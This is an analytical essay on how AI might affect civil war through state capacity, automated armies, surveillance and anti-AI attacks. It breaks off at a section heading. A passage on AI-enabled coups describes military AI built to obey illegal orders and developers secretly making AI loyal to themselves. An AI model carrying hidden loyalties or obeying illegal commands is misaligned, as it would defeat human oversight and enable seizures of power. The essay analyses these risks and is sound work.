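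The record is more mixed when software makes the decisions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used machine learning on satellite images and mobile-phone records to decide who should receive emergency cash. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) found that this method missed 4% to 21% fewer of the people who should have qualified than the geographic options the government had considered. It would have missed 9% to 35% more than a complete register of households. Togo had no such register, so AI partly made up for a weak administration.

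In Senegal, by contrast, tax inspectors were far better than an algorithm at choosing whom to audit. The tax authority let inspectors choose half of its audits and used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the algorithm's audits found 89% less evasion and that inspectors were less likely to carry them out. The algorithm had only poor data, while the inspectors knew things about local firms that were not in any file. Newer AI can handle messier information, but it still needs someone to have recorded that information.

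None of these studies measured conflict, and most took place where the government was already in control. The weak states with the greatest risk of civil war often lack officials, electricity and safe roads in the areas that matter most. Afghanistan's government had digital payrolls and large biometric databases, yet it collapsed within weeks in August 2021. Such systems strengthen whoever holds them, and Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the Taliban had taken control of several.

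AI should help governments most in countries with a middling administration, where officials exist but waste time, lose money or take bribes. A government that has lost half its territory probably needs soldiers, money and a political settlement far more than better software.

### What if soldiers could not refuse?

Even a dictator needs soldiers and police who will carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need restrains rulers. If a government mistreats the people its soldiers come from, the army may overthrow it, or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers and units can also refuse particular orders. In the Philippines in February 1986, a marine commander repeatedly delayed carrying out orders to fire on a camp held by rebel troops and surrounded by crowds of civilians. President Ferdinand Marcos fled the next day.

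AI could weaken this restraint by replacing the people who might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems would not form their own power bases or oppose a ruler out of personal conviction, provided the government controls them. A ruler with such forces would also have less reason to bargain. Von Knebel argues that European governments extended the vote partly because they needed citizens to fight in mass armies, and that most universal suffrage laws came around major wars.

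In the joining condition, automated forces would raise r, the expected harm from rebelling, because they would not hesitate or desert. They would also raise G if rulers used them more brutally than they could use human troops. Replacing soldiers with machines would also make civil wars less likely to start through desertion. Syria's war grew partly out of desertions in 2011, when soldiers left the army rather than fire on protesters and some of the deserters formed the Free Syrian Army. Machines would not defect with their weapons and training, although opponents might capture or hack them. If the government kept control of its machines, rebellion would probably become rarer even as people had more reasons to rebel.

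Myanmar's military offers an early and partial example. Many of its soldiers have deserted, and conscription since 2024 has not filled the gaps. The military has instead relied more on air power, carrying out 1,134 airstrikes in the first five months of 2025, up from 197 in the same months of 2023. ACLED concludes that drones have partly compensated for the shortage of soldiers. But machines cannot yet govern territory, and the military still cannot station troops in many parts of the country. ACLED doubts that air power will decisively change the balance on the ground.

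### Coups instead of rebellions?

Automated forces would be hard to defeat from outside but might be easier to take over from inside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the observation that anyone who seizes power has needed many other people to cooperate. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might manage without them. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

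- A head of state could have military AI built to obey the leader personally, even when the orders were illegal.
- People who develop the AI could secretly make it loyal to themselves, and the armed forces could then adopt it without knowing.
- A few people could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's, and use it to plan a takeover or to break into other systems.

Von Knebel, by contrast, expects military automation to make coups against autocrats less likely. The two arguments are about different plotters. A colonel who wants to overthrow the president has to persuade troops to follow, and could not do this if the troops were replaced by machines that obeyed only the president. The president, however, could use the same machines to shut down parliament or cancel an election. Automation may therefore reduce the number of people who could attempt a coup while making it easier for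 the few who remain, so its effect on how often coups happen is hard to predict.

A quick coup can lead to civil war if the security forces split. The leaders of Sudan's army and the RSF seized power together in October 2021 and were at war with each other eighteen months later. The war began as a struggle between two armed organisations at the top of the state. Low rural wages did not cause that split, though they may have made it cheaper for both sides to recruit.

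The number of people who control the machines would therefore matter greatly. Many rulers divide their armed forces between rival commanders so that no single commander can overthrow them. If each commander had a separate automated force, commanders in a dispute could start a war quickly, without recruiting or persuading anyone. If one person controlled every machine, a split would be less likely, but that person would be hard to stop.

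These arguments concern AI that could replace most soldiers. Kempkey and colleagues report that no one has yet used in combat groups of armed drones that choose and attack targets without human input. Armies still need people to guard bases, search houses and repair equipment, and those people can refuse orders.

### Who gets access first?

Rebels can adopt new tools quickly because they have little bureaucracy and strong reasons to experiment. Governments usually start more slowly but can buy more of them.

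| Resource | Governments | Rebels |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | Can buy the best services, unless cost or sanctions prevent it | Can download open models |
| Equipment | Arms deals, factories, import controls | Commercial goods, captured weapons, foreign sponsors |
| Data | Tax, identity and phone records | Local knowledge, captured records |
| Skilled people | Regular staff and foreign trainers | Volunteers, deserters, veterans of other wars |
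| Money | Taxes, loans and aid | Loot, local taxes, donations |

Rebels trail governments least in software. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone with suitable computers can use them without permission. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best of these models trailed the leading closed ones by about three months on average. A company can close the account of a customer it identifies as an armed group, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

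Open models also help poor governments, whose ministries can run their own AI if they cannot afford a foreign service or do not trust one with their records. Since both sides can get similar software at about the same time, software alone is unlikely to decide many wars. The other factors in the table will usually make the difference, and governments lead in most of them. Myanmar's military overtook the rebels in drones through its money, foreign allies and influence over trade, not through better ideas, and it copied some of the rebels' designs.

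A government without those advantages may not catch up. A state that cannot police its countryside or control its borders will struggle to cut off an armed group's supplies, and rebels there need only modest improvements to survive. Present AI and cheap drones therefore seem likely to widen the gap between strong and weak states. Strong states, where civil war was already rare, should become even harder to challenge, while some weak states will face rebels better equipped than any they have fought before.

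Labour-replacing AI would favour governments more clearly if the best machines were expensive and only a few suppliers sold them. But a poor government might then depend on a foreign company or ally for its army, and could lose the means to defend itself if that supplier withdrew. If capable machines became as cheap and easy to buy as commercial drones are now, a rich businessman, a criminal network or a neighbouring state could create a rebel army without winning over recruits, and the motives that mattered would be the funder's.

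## Does surveillance prevent rebellion or provoke it?

Surveillance discourages rebellion when it helps a government find organisers and leave everyone else alone, but it can provoke rebellion when the government uses it against a whole ethnic group or region. Fairly good evidence shows that facial recognition helped Chinese police contain unrest in the 2010s. But unrest in a strong state is very different from civil war, and studies of mobile phones, which include countries at war, reach opposite conclusions.

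### Why it matters whom the state punishes

Selective repression is state violence aimed at actual dissidents, while indiscriminate repression falls on a whole group or area. The joining condition shows why the difference matters. Suppose the state punishes a share p₁ of rebels and a share p₀ of people who stay at home, and the punishment does harm H. Then the extra harm a person expects from joining is

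r = (p₁ − p₀) × H

The person from the first section has L = 90, G = 30 and w = 100. If H is 100 and the state punishes 40% of rebels and nobody else, r is 40 and the person stays home. If surveillance raises that share to 70%, r rises to 70 and the person has even more reason to stay home.

But suppose the police reach 70% by rounding up most of the young men in the area, including 60% of those who never rebelled. Then r is only 10. Joining brings a gain of 120 and a loss of 110, so the person joins, even though the state punishes more rebels than before. Any anger about the round-ups would also raise G.

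The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explains in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) why selective violence is hard. Guerrillas hide among civilians, so each side relies on local people to denounce its enemies. People inform when they feel safe from revenge, often to settle private feuds. They are too frightened to talk where the two sides are evenly matched, and they have little to report where one side has complete control, because few people there are helping the enemy. Kalyvas therefore expects most selective violence in areas that one side controls firmly but not completely. His model accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in violence in data from the Greek civil war.

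Digital surveillance could loosen this constraint, because intercepting a message puts no informer at risk. A government might then identify its opponents even in contested areas, though it would still need police who could reach them. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* found that governments unable to target dissidents tended to use counterproductive force. Better information would remove this cause of indiscriminate repression, but it would not restrain a ruler who wanted to punish the whole group.

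### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on AI. It matches 9,267 reports of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. The data cover 344 prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces.

When unrest in a Chinese prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A simple comparison could therefore make AI look like a cause of unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, because a thunderstorm can affect whether people protest in a particular place on days when others are protesting in several parts of China. They tested if weather that favoured unrest had less effect where police had already bought more AI.

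One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that identifying people mattered more than filming them. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect either. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects better-run local governments.

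The statistical evidence is moderate. In two of the four versions of the main analysis, the result for AI alone was significant only at the 10% level. The coefficients also imply that AI made almost no difference to unrest in average weather, so it seems to have limited surges of unrest without lowering the usual level. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats, although the results were similar for all three. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

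These contracts date from 2013 to 2019, so the findings are about an older technology, facial recognition, which can identify a person in a crowd. Current AI can also read messages and transcribe calls in many languages, which used to require a large staff. That could make surveillance much more effective, but more recent research on China has looked mainly at attitudes and everyday behaviour, not unrest.

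Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two online experiments with more than 2,000 people in China. They told some participants about the state's aims in using surveillance, then asked how acceptable participants found four kinds of digital control, including cameras in public places. They conclude that people weigh the risks and benefits of each technology rather than accepting or rejecting surveillance as a whole. However, people who say in a survey that they dislike a technology may never protest against it, and those who fear the state may not answer honestly.

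A separate paper, Chen and Zhan's *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argues that surveillance makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk of breaking the rules. Surveillance might become less effective at deterring protest in the same way. It probably would not if the police kept arresting organisers, because people would then have no reason to think the risk had fallen.

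### More arrests and less welfare

A government that cannot tell its determined opponents from mildly dissatisfied people has to keep many people reasonably content. If it can identify the determined opponents, arresting them and spending less on everyone else may be cheaper. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) tested this idea on China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system, using data from about 3,000 counties.

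The first phase linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity checks in hotels, stations and internet cafés. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. By 2005, about 40 prefectures had finished this phase and some 280 had not. After that, security spending rose 11.6% more in counties with the completed system than in the others. A second method, which accounts for earlier spending, gives a difference of 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

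The second phase added street cameras, which 660 counties tried first. These counties made about 0.1 more political arrests a year than the others, a large increase given that the average was only 0.13.

Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly where the first phase was complete. The shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so that extra spending cannot explain all of it.

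The findings on arrests are more convincing than those on public services. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase was complete. In the second phase, Xu found declines in hospital beds and in the production of crops such as grain, but no clear effect on welfare centres or school enrolment. City cameras are unlikely to have reduced grain production, and the counties with cameras may simply have been urbanising faster.

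Still, Xu's study gives some support to a step in the intelligence curse argument, that rulers with less to fear from the public will spend less on it. Such a government might be safer, but only while its surveillance worked.

The effect of surveillance also depends on how a government uses the information. Xu describes how officials in Venezuela received a searchable list of several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez from office. After the list came out in 2004, the earnings of the people it identified as opponents fell by 5%, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. Imprisoning opponents keeps them out of a rebellion, at least for a while, but taking away their jobs lowers w and probably raises G, which makes them more likely to join one.

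### The internet and state killings in Syria

The political scientist Anita Gohdes (2014) studied how internet access affected the Syrian government's violence during the civil war. She found that in provinces with full internet access, about one in four killings were targeted, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

Gohdes (2020) argues in *Repression Technology* that governments can use internet traffic to find particular opponents, especially in areas they do not fully control. Cutting off internet access makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but it also deprives the government of this information, so its violence becomes less targeted. This fits Kalyvas's theory, because informers are scarce in contested areas and digital information should be most useful there.

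However, a government that has already decided to bombard an area may cut the internet there first, in which case the lack of information did not cause the indiscriminate violence. According to EFF, a digital rights organisation, an earlier analysis by Gohdes found that government killings rose sharply just before and during national internet shutdowns between March 2011 and September 2013. Gohdes suggests that the government used the shutdowns for tactical advantage. The evidence that internet access and targeted killing go together is therefore stronger than the evidence that one causes the other.

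A government can kill more people even when a larger share of its killings are targeted. One that kills 400 people in a province, 100 of them deliberately chosen, is more selective (25%) than one that kills 150 in another province and deliberately chooses 10 (about 7%), but it kills far more people.

### Why did phones have opposite effects in Africa and Iraq?

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, divided Africa into 10,674 squares about 55 kilometres across and compared mobile coverage in 2007 with deadly organised violence in 2008. An otherwise average square without coverage had about a 1% chance of violence. Coverage increased that chance by 50% in their basic model, and by up to nearly 300% when they compared squares within the same country.

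Their explanation is that phones help rebel leaders supervise scattered fighters and coordinate attacks over long distances. Phones also spread news of government atrocities. Better coordination would reduce the number of fighters a rebellion needs, and the news would raise G.

Phone companies choose where to build their masts, so the researchers also used the quality of each country's regulation to predict its coverage. With this method, they estimated that coverage raised the chance of violence by 29 percentage points, which is hard to believe when only 3.3% of squares had any violence. Phones may also make violence easier to report, which could explain the result. Pierskalla and Hollenbach reply that the effect should then be strongest in remote areas, but they found it was weaker far from capital cities.

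Bailard (2015) studied ethnic groups instead of map squares and found mixed support for two possible explanations of the link between phones and conflict. So the African evidence is better at showing that violence was more common where people had phone coverage than at showing why.

In Iraq, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found the opposite in a study published in 2015. Pierskalla and Hollenbach, describing an early version of it, report that successful insurgent attacks fell in districts where the phone network expanded. Shapiro and Weidmann attribute this to phone surveillance by American and Iraqi forces and to programmes that encouraged people to inform on insurgents. Insurgents also found phones useful, and they generally spared the phone masts while attacking other infrastructure.

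The two results are compatible if phones help rebels almost everywhere but help governments only where they can intercept calls, persuade civilians to report what they know, and send forces quickly enough to act on the information. American and Iraqi forces could do this in much of Iraq, but many African governments could not. Pierskalla and Hollenbach say that attempts to use phones to monitor violence in Africa had been rare.

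This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. One counted any deadly organised violence and the other counted successful insurgent attacks, so some of the difference in their results may come from what they measured. A better test would compare the effect of new phone masts in strongly and weakly policed areas of the same country. Both studies are also mainly about where people fight, and they offer less evidence on whether a war starts.

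AI could give a poor government part of the advantage that American forces had in Iraq, because the government would need far fewer analysts. But it would still need access to the phone network and loyal forces nearby. Where it lacks them, rebels may gain more from AI than it does, as seems to have happened with phones.

### Ten thousand innocent suspects

Even an accurate surveillance system makes a lot of mistakes when it is looking for something rare. Suppose 100 people in a region of a million are organising a rebellion, and a system identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of its suspects would be guilty.

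If the police treat this as a list of people to investigate, it could be very useful. A second check that is just as accurate but makes its mistakes independently would leave them with 81 organisers and about 100 innocent people. But if the second check relies on the same phone records and makes the same mistakes, it would remove hardly anyone.

If the police instead detain everyone on the original list, they may create more rebels than they catch. If each innocent detainee has five close relatives, and one in 500 of those relatives takes up arms in response, the detentions would create 100 new rebels while imprisoning 90 organisers.

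For most people in the region, staying out of the rebellion is still much safer than joining, because the state wrongly detains only 1% of them. The danger is greater if the mistakes fall mostly on one group. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 innocent suspects belong to an ethnic minority of 100,000 people. The police would then detain about 8% of the minority and 0.2% of everyone else. Members of the minority would have good reason to see this as collective punishment, even if nobody designed the software to target them.

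Better AI should make fewer mistakes, but for even half the suspects in this example to be organisers, the system could flag only about one innocent person in 11,000. A government may also struggle to learn how accurate its system is, because people in detention have few chances to prove their innocence. If developers train the system on past arrests, it will learn to repeat the police's mistakes.

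Detailed information about individuals does not always make repression selective, since some governments deliberately detain people on a huge scale. In Xinjiang, Chinese authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. According to a leaked Chinese document that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week in June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training and placed 706 in criminal detention.

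No large rebellion followed in Xinjiang. Indiscriminate repression is most likely to drive people into a rebellion when a nearby rebel force can protect them, and Xinjiang had no such force.

### Fewer protests or hidden grievance?

Protests can decline without people becoming more content. Suppose ten people all want the government to go. The first will protest alone, the second will join if one other person is protesting, the third if two are, and so on. If the police do nothing, all ten end up protesting. If the police arrest the first person beforehand, the other nine are just as discontented, but none of them protests because each is waiting for others to start.

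The economist Timur Kuran used reasoning like this to explain why revolutions often surprise everyone. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so neither the government nor their neighbours know how many people share those opinions.

Surveillance can uncover some of these opinions, but it also gives people more reason to hide them. In Xu's data, counties with and without the new cameras were making similar numbers of political arrests by 2017. Xu could not tell whether this was because the police had already arrested most of the active dissidents or because people had learned to avoid attention.

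Governments can reduce this problem by keeping surveillance out of sight. Guo and Kostka's *Knowing Is Disturbing* describes digital control in authoritarian states as largely hidden from the public and normalised by propaganda. But surveillance can't deter people who don't know about it, even if it helps catch them. Xu suggests that governments may therefore publicise a few arrests as a warning and keep quiet about the rest.

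AI might detect hidden discontent from signs such as changes in whom people contact or what they buy. In principle, a government could use this information to fix whatever was making people angry, which would lower G. Xu's results suggest that Chinese local governments used better information more for arrests than for welfare.

### What if the system fails?

If the police can no longer find the first protester, all ten people in the example could be protesting the next day. Effective surveillance may therefore make unrest rarer but more sudden.

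Hidden grievance can bring down a government peacefully if nobody is willing and able to fight over it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one of the densest networks of informers in history, yet the government lost control within weeks in the autumn of 1989. There was no civil war, because the security forces did not fight to save the regime and the opposition had no army.

A surveillance system may be most likely to fail during a crisis. Protesters may damage cameras, a foreign supplier may withdraw its software, or officials may stop cooperating. Rulers can also cut off their own surveillance by shutting down the internet to stop a protest. In each case r falls quickly while G stays high, and a government that has cut public services has few other ways to win people over. If it panics and represses everyone, r falls further.

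A split within the regime is more dangerous than a technical failure because it gives discontented people an armed force to join. Xu argues that digital surveillance makes rulers less dependent on the army, which should reduce the risk of a military takeover. But the officials who run the system also gain power, since they can watch the ruler's allies and rivals as easily as the public.

If those officials and the army ended up on opposite sides, the officials would have the databases and the army would have most of the weapons (or the machines, if the state had automated its forces). The officials could quickly find their enemies' supporters and families. If they used ethnicity as a proxy for loyalty, even people with no interest in the original dispute might need an armed group to protect them.

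## Is AI itself becoming a reason for political violence?

AI has become a reason for a small number of attacks in the United States and Europe, although most opposition to it is lawful. The attackers seem motivated by grievance, not gain. They have no army, territory or steady income, and they live in countries with effective police, so their attacks are very far from the start of a civil war.

### Two attacks in April 2026

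On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the City-County Council in Indianapolis, and left a note that said "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a data centre in the city's Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood. The local development commission had approved the project on 1 April, according to Good Morning America (2026).

Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" and had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported on it. There is no publicly known court case. Gibson continued to support the project. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) described opposition to data centres in the county as widespread, but said this was the first time it had turned violent.

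Four days after the shooting, a firebomb set fire to a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Federal prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw it. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026), he was carrying kerosene and a document calling for AI executives and investors to be killed.

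Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges, one of which carries a sentence of five to 20 years. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* also reports eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Newsday (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his lawyer said in July that he had acute psychosis during the attack, and that the court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August. A preliminary hearing decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

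If the lawyer is right, the case is weaker evidence of how anger at AI affects people in general. AI may still have played a part, because a seriously ill person can choose a target for political reasons.

### The accountability gap

The terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage proposed in April 2026 that such attacks happen because AI gives people economic, institutional and personal grievances and spreads too fast for institutions to deal with them. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) summarises his central idea, the "accountability gap", which exists when an AI system contributes to a harmful decision that no person has clearly made.

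Suppose a government agency uses AI to reject someone's claim for disability benefits. The official followed the software's recommendation, a contractor installed the software, and the developers don't know the claimant, so it is hard for the claimant to tell whom to blame. Veilleux-Lepage expects the claimant's anger to shift to people and buildings that visibly represent AI. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* says data centres give the system "a physical address". If executives hire more guards, attackers may turn to easier targets, such as local councillors or the power lines that supply a data centre.

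This is a theoretical framework, not a test, and it does not predict how often attacks will happen. Hundreds of millions of people may worry about AI, but hardly any of them attack anyone, so the grievances alone cannot explain who becomes violent.

The two April attacks are also poor examples of the gap. Gibson had publicly supported a particular data centre, so opponents knew whom to blame. The document that police found on Moreno-Gama was about a feared future harm and blamed the people who run and fund AI companies. In both cases the attacker seems to have chosen someone with real influence over what they opposed.

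The gap could also make violence less likely. If nobody seems responsible, some people may give up or blame bad luck. Researchers could test this by describing the same harmful decision to two randomly assigned groups, telling one that an official made it and the other that an AI system did. They could then ask people whom they blame and what they would do about it.

### A new cause or a new target?

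Jordyn Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University, calls AI's role in driving political violence "a very new phenomenon" in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, instead describes the recent attacks as part of a much older pattern of anti-technology extremism. These extremists see technology as one connected system and want to destroy it. They believe it threatens people's material security, sense of what it means to be human, and survival.

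Violent opponents of technology attack both people who represent it and the infrastructure it depends on. In the United States, Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996. Recent attacks in Europe have mostly been on infrastructure. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes a fire that anarchists started in November 2025 at the construction site of an AI data centre in Meudon, France. At the start of 2026, a German anarchist network called the Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin, cutting off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The group said it was acting against the fossil fuel industry and AI's demand for electricity.

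The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, on targets such as railways and a Tesla factory, so concern about today's AI cannot be why it took up sabotage. AI may have changed which targets groups like this choose and what they say in their statements afterwards more than how much violence they commit. Moreno-Gama is more likely to have been driven to violence by fear of AI itself, if the allegations are true.

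Nobody has a reliable count of anti-technology attacks. Lubrano points out that there is no comprehensive database, and that existing ones often file these attacks under labels such as "left-wing" or "radical environmentalist". According to Europol, left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. But many of those attacks may have been unrelated to technology, and a share can rise just because other kinds of terrorism have become rarer.

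Lubrano expects further escalation, partly because publicity for one attack can inspire others. That is plausible, but these movements can also fade. Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, an eco-extremist network that emerged in Mexico in 2011, claimed 48 attacks and has since become much less active.

Evidence about public support is also thin. The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, examined social media posts about AI and found that a small but growing number were violent. The most common threat was to sabotage data centres. Some people praised the attack on Altman, but far fewer than had praised the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024.

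People who post about AI are not a random sample of the public, and threats are often hard to tell from jokes. A representative survey that asked the same questions every year would show much more clearly whether support for violence is growing.

### What do the attackers want?

The complaints behind anti-AI violence differ, and so do the people they lead attackers to blame.

| Complaint | Likely targets | Recent example |
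|---|---|---|
| Lost work | Employers, AI companies | None among the attacks above |
| Local costs of data centres | Councillors, building sites | Shooting at Gibson's home |
| Fear of human extinction | AI executives and researchers | Attack on Altman's home |
| Surveillance, war and damage to nature | Data centres, power lines | Fires in Meudon and Berlin |

Job loss has so far been more a common complaint online than a clear motive for attacks. That could change, since the riots of 1830 broke out partly because machines had deprived farm labourers of their winter income.

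Data centres cause problems for their neighbours, such as noise and heavy use of water and electricity, while many of the benefits go elsewhere. They used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and the US Department of Energy expects that share to reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Residents who want lower bills have a material interest in stopping a project. But this isn't greed in the strict sense, because shooting at a councillor's house doesn't in itself earn the shooter any money.

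Fear of extinction is an unusual grievance because the harm has not happened. It still fits the definition if people think it is unjust for a few companies to put everyone at risk. Everyone would benefit from avoiding extinction whether or not they fought for it, so people who fear it are more likely to turn violent if they value sacrifice for its own sake. The Soufan Center says that the online activity of Altman's attacker progressed from an interest in AI safety to an endorsement of martyrdom.

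A grievance far too weak to make someone join a rebel army can still be strong enough to make them commit sabotage. In the joining condition, L is zero for all these attackers, because they expect no pay or loot. For a single attack, w is also close to zero, since someone can commit sabotage at night and go to work in the morning. The condition then becomes G > r. A person with G = 30 would attack if r were only 20 because they expected to get away unseen. To join an unpaid rebel army full-time, with w = 100 and r = 40, the same person would need a G of more than 140.

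### What separates these attacks from a civil war?

Neither of the April attacks killed anyone, so they fall far short of UCDP's threshold for even a minor conflict. UCDP also requires an organised group, so a series of murders by unconnected individuals would not qualify however many people died.

**Organisation.** The Counter Extremism Project notes that two incidents "do not establish a unified movement". Moreno-Gama's document invited others to join him. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that police later looked for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. Even if she was involved, two people are far too few to fight a civil war. Lubrano finds some coordination among the European attacks, but attributes most of the recent violence to lone actors and small, decentralised cells.

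Burning a cable costs very little, so saboteurs don't need the revenue that the Tamil Tigers needed. But they have no income to feed and arm full-time fighters, and destroying a data centre doesn't provide any.

**Territory.** None of these attackers controls a town or a stretch of countryside where fighters could train and hide. The Vulkangruppe has lasted since 2011 by staying secret, and secrecy makes it hard to recruit or govern many people.

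**A weak state.** These attacks took place in countries where police can usually investigate a crime anywhere. Police arrested Moreno-Gama within hours. The Berlin attack shows that even a strong state can struggle to protect every power line, but damaging infrastructure is much easier than surviving a fight with the army.

Anger at AI could matter more in a country that already has a rebellion with other causes. A rebel group could recruit people by citing a data centre's demand for water, or attack the building because the government depends on it.

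### Does anger at AI follow group lines?

The grievances most closely linked to civil war are those of ethnic groups that a government shuts out of power. Opposition to AI mostly cuts across such groups. The Counter Extremism Project says it comes from all parts of the political spectrum, and Lubrano finds anti-technology violence among anarchists, eco-fascists and people with no clear ideology. People who agree only about AI may struggle to form a lasting rebel organisation, because they would want very different governments if they won.

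Anger at AI can also accompany an older hatred. AlterNet reports that two self-described ecofascists who attacked a mosque in San Diego cited "AI slop", a term for low-quality AI-generated content, as a motivation. Muslims are not responsible for AI-generated content, so the attackers probably chose their target much more because of their existing beliefs. Violence of this kind would be between groups rather than against the state.

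The danger would be greater if the harms from AI fell mainly on one group. Suppose a government builds most of its data centres in a minority's home region and wells there run dry as a result, while the ruling group gets the jobs and tax revenue. Opposition to AI would then be part of a dispute about who holds power, much like disputes over oil and mines. The minority would also have shared leaders and a territory. None of the recent attacks came out of a dispute like this.

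### Do elections and protests absorb the anger?

In the United States, people who oppose data centres have many peaceful ways to do so, and they use them. The Soufan Center cites a count of hundreds of local opposition groups in 42 states by the end of 2025. In Indianapolis, organisers from the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councillors in April to expect a fight at the next election. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reports that anger over data centres has since fuelled campaigns against sitting councillors.

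These channels plausibly prevent some violence, because people can sometimes use them to stop a project without risking prison. But the comparison doesn't prove this, because the same places also have strong police forces, and most people would not shoot at a councillor even if they had no vote. A better test would compare similar data centre projects in places where residents can challenge them and places where they can't.

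Elections can also provoke violence, and the Soufan Center warns that local races could become dangerous for candidates who support data centres. The shooting at Gibson's home came days after the development commission ruled against opponents, so a fair hearing may not satisfy everyone who loses.

Peaceful channels can address some complaints about AI better than others. A council can reject a data centre or limit its water use, but it can't do much about the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Altman's attacker had previously joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, and his lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. The group has distanced itself from the attack. One person's case is weak evidence, especially since psychosis may have played a role, but it shows that access to peaceful activism does not always prevent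 violence.

AI that replaces workers could weaken strikes, one of the most important peaceful ways to apply pressure. The economy would also depend more on data centres and power lines, so sabotaging them would do more harm. People with a serious grievance might then see sabotage as the only pressure they could still apply. This is an inference, and governments would presumably guard those sites far more heavily.

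### The risk of treating opponents as extremists

Veilleux-Lepage warns that governments could make violence more likely by treating opposition to AI as extremism. People who come under suspicion for lawful protest may conclude that peaceful methods are useless. Lubrano makes a similar argument and adds that heavy surveillance would seem to confirm what anti-technology extremists already say about the state.

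American police have started to use the label of anti-tech extremism. OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) summarises a WIRED report that officials are concerned about future violence linked to anti-AI movements. Lubrano also criticises the US government's new counter-terrorism strategy for making far-left terrorism a top priority, because anti-technology violence comes from several ideologies and the anarchist attacks rarely hurt anyone.

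The US Attorney in San Francisco said the government would treat the Altman firebombing as domestic terrorism if it turned out that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy by force. Prosecuting a person for an alleged crime is selective, in the sense used for repression in civil wars, but investigating everyone who attends meetings against data centres would not be.

The United States has no rebel force for angry people to join, so the more likely result of such investigations would be a few more lone attackers. Police could also lose information. Members of peaceful groups are well placed to notice when someone in an online chat starts talking about killing executives, but they are less likely to report it if they expect the police to investigate them too.

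Some precautions avoid this problem because they don't require the police to suspect anyone. Lubrano recommends better protection for likely targets and backup connections, so that one burned cable cannot cut off a whole district. The Counter Extremism Project recommends that companies disclose how much water and electricity a data centre will use, that residents have a real chance to appeal, and that a named person be responsible for harmful AI decisions. The last measure would narrow the accountability gap, though it might also give angry people a clearer target.

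## Could AI lead to war without strengthening either motive?

In theory, it could. If AI is about to make a government much stronger, a group that can still fight the government may do so before it loses the chance, even if its members are no greedier or more aggrieved than before. Research on oil discoveries and long civil wars gives this idea some support, but nobody has tested whether it holds for AI.

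### Why don't the two sides make a deal?

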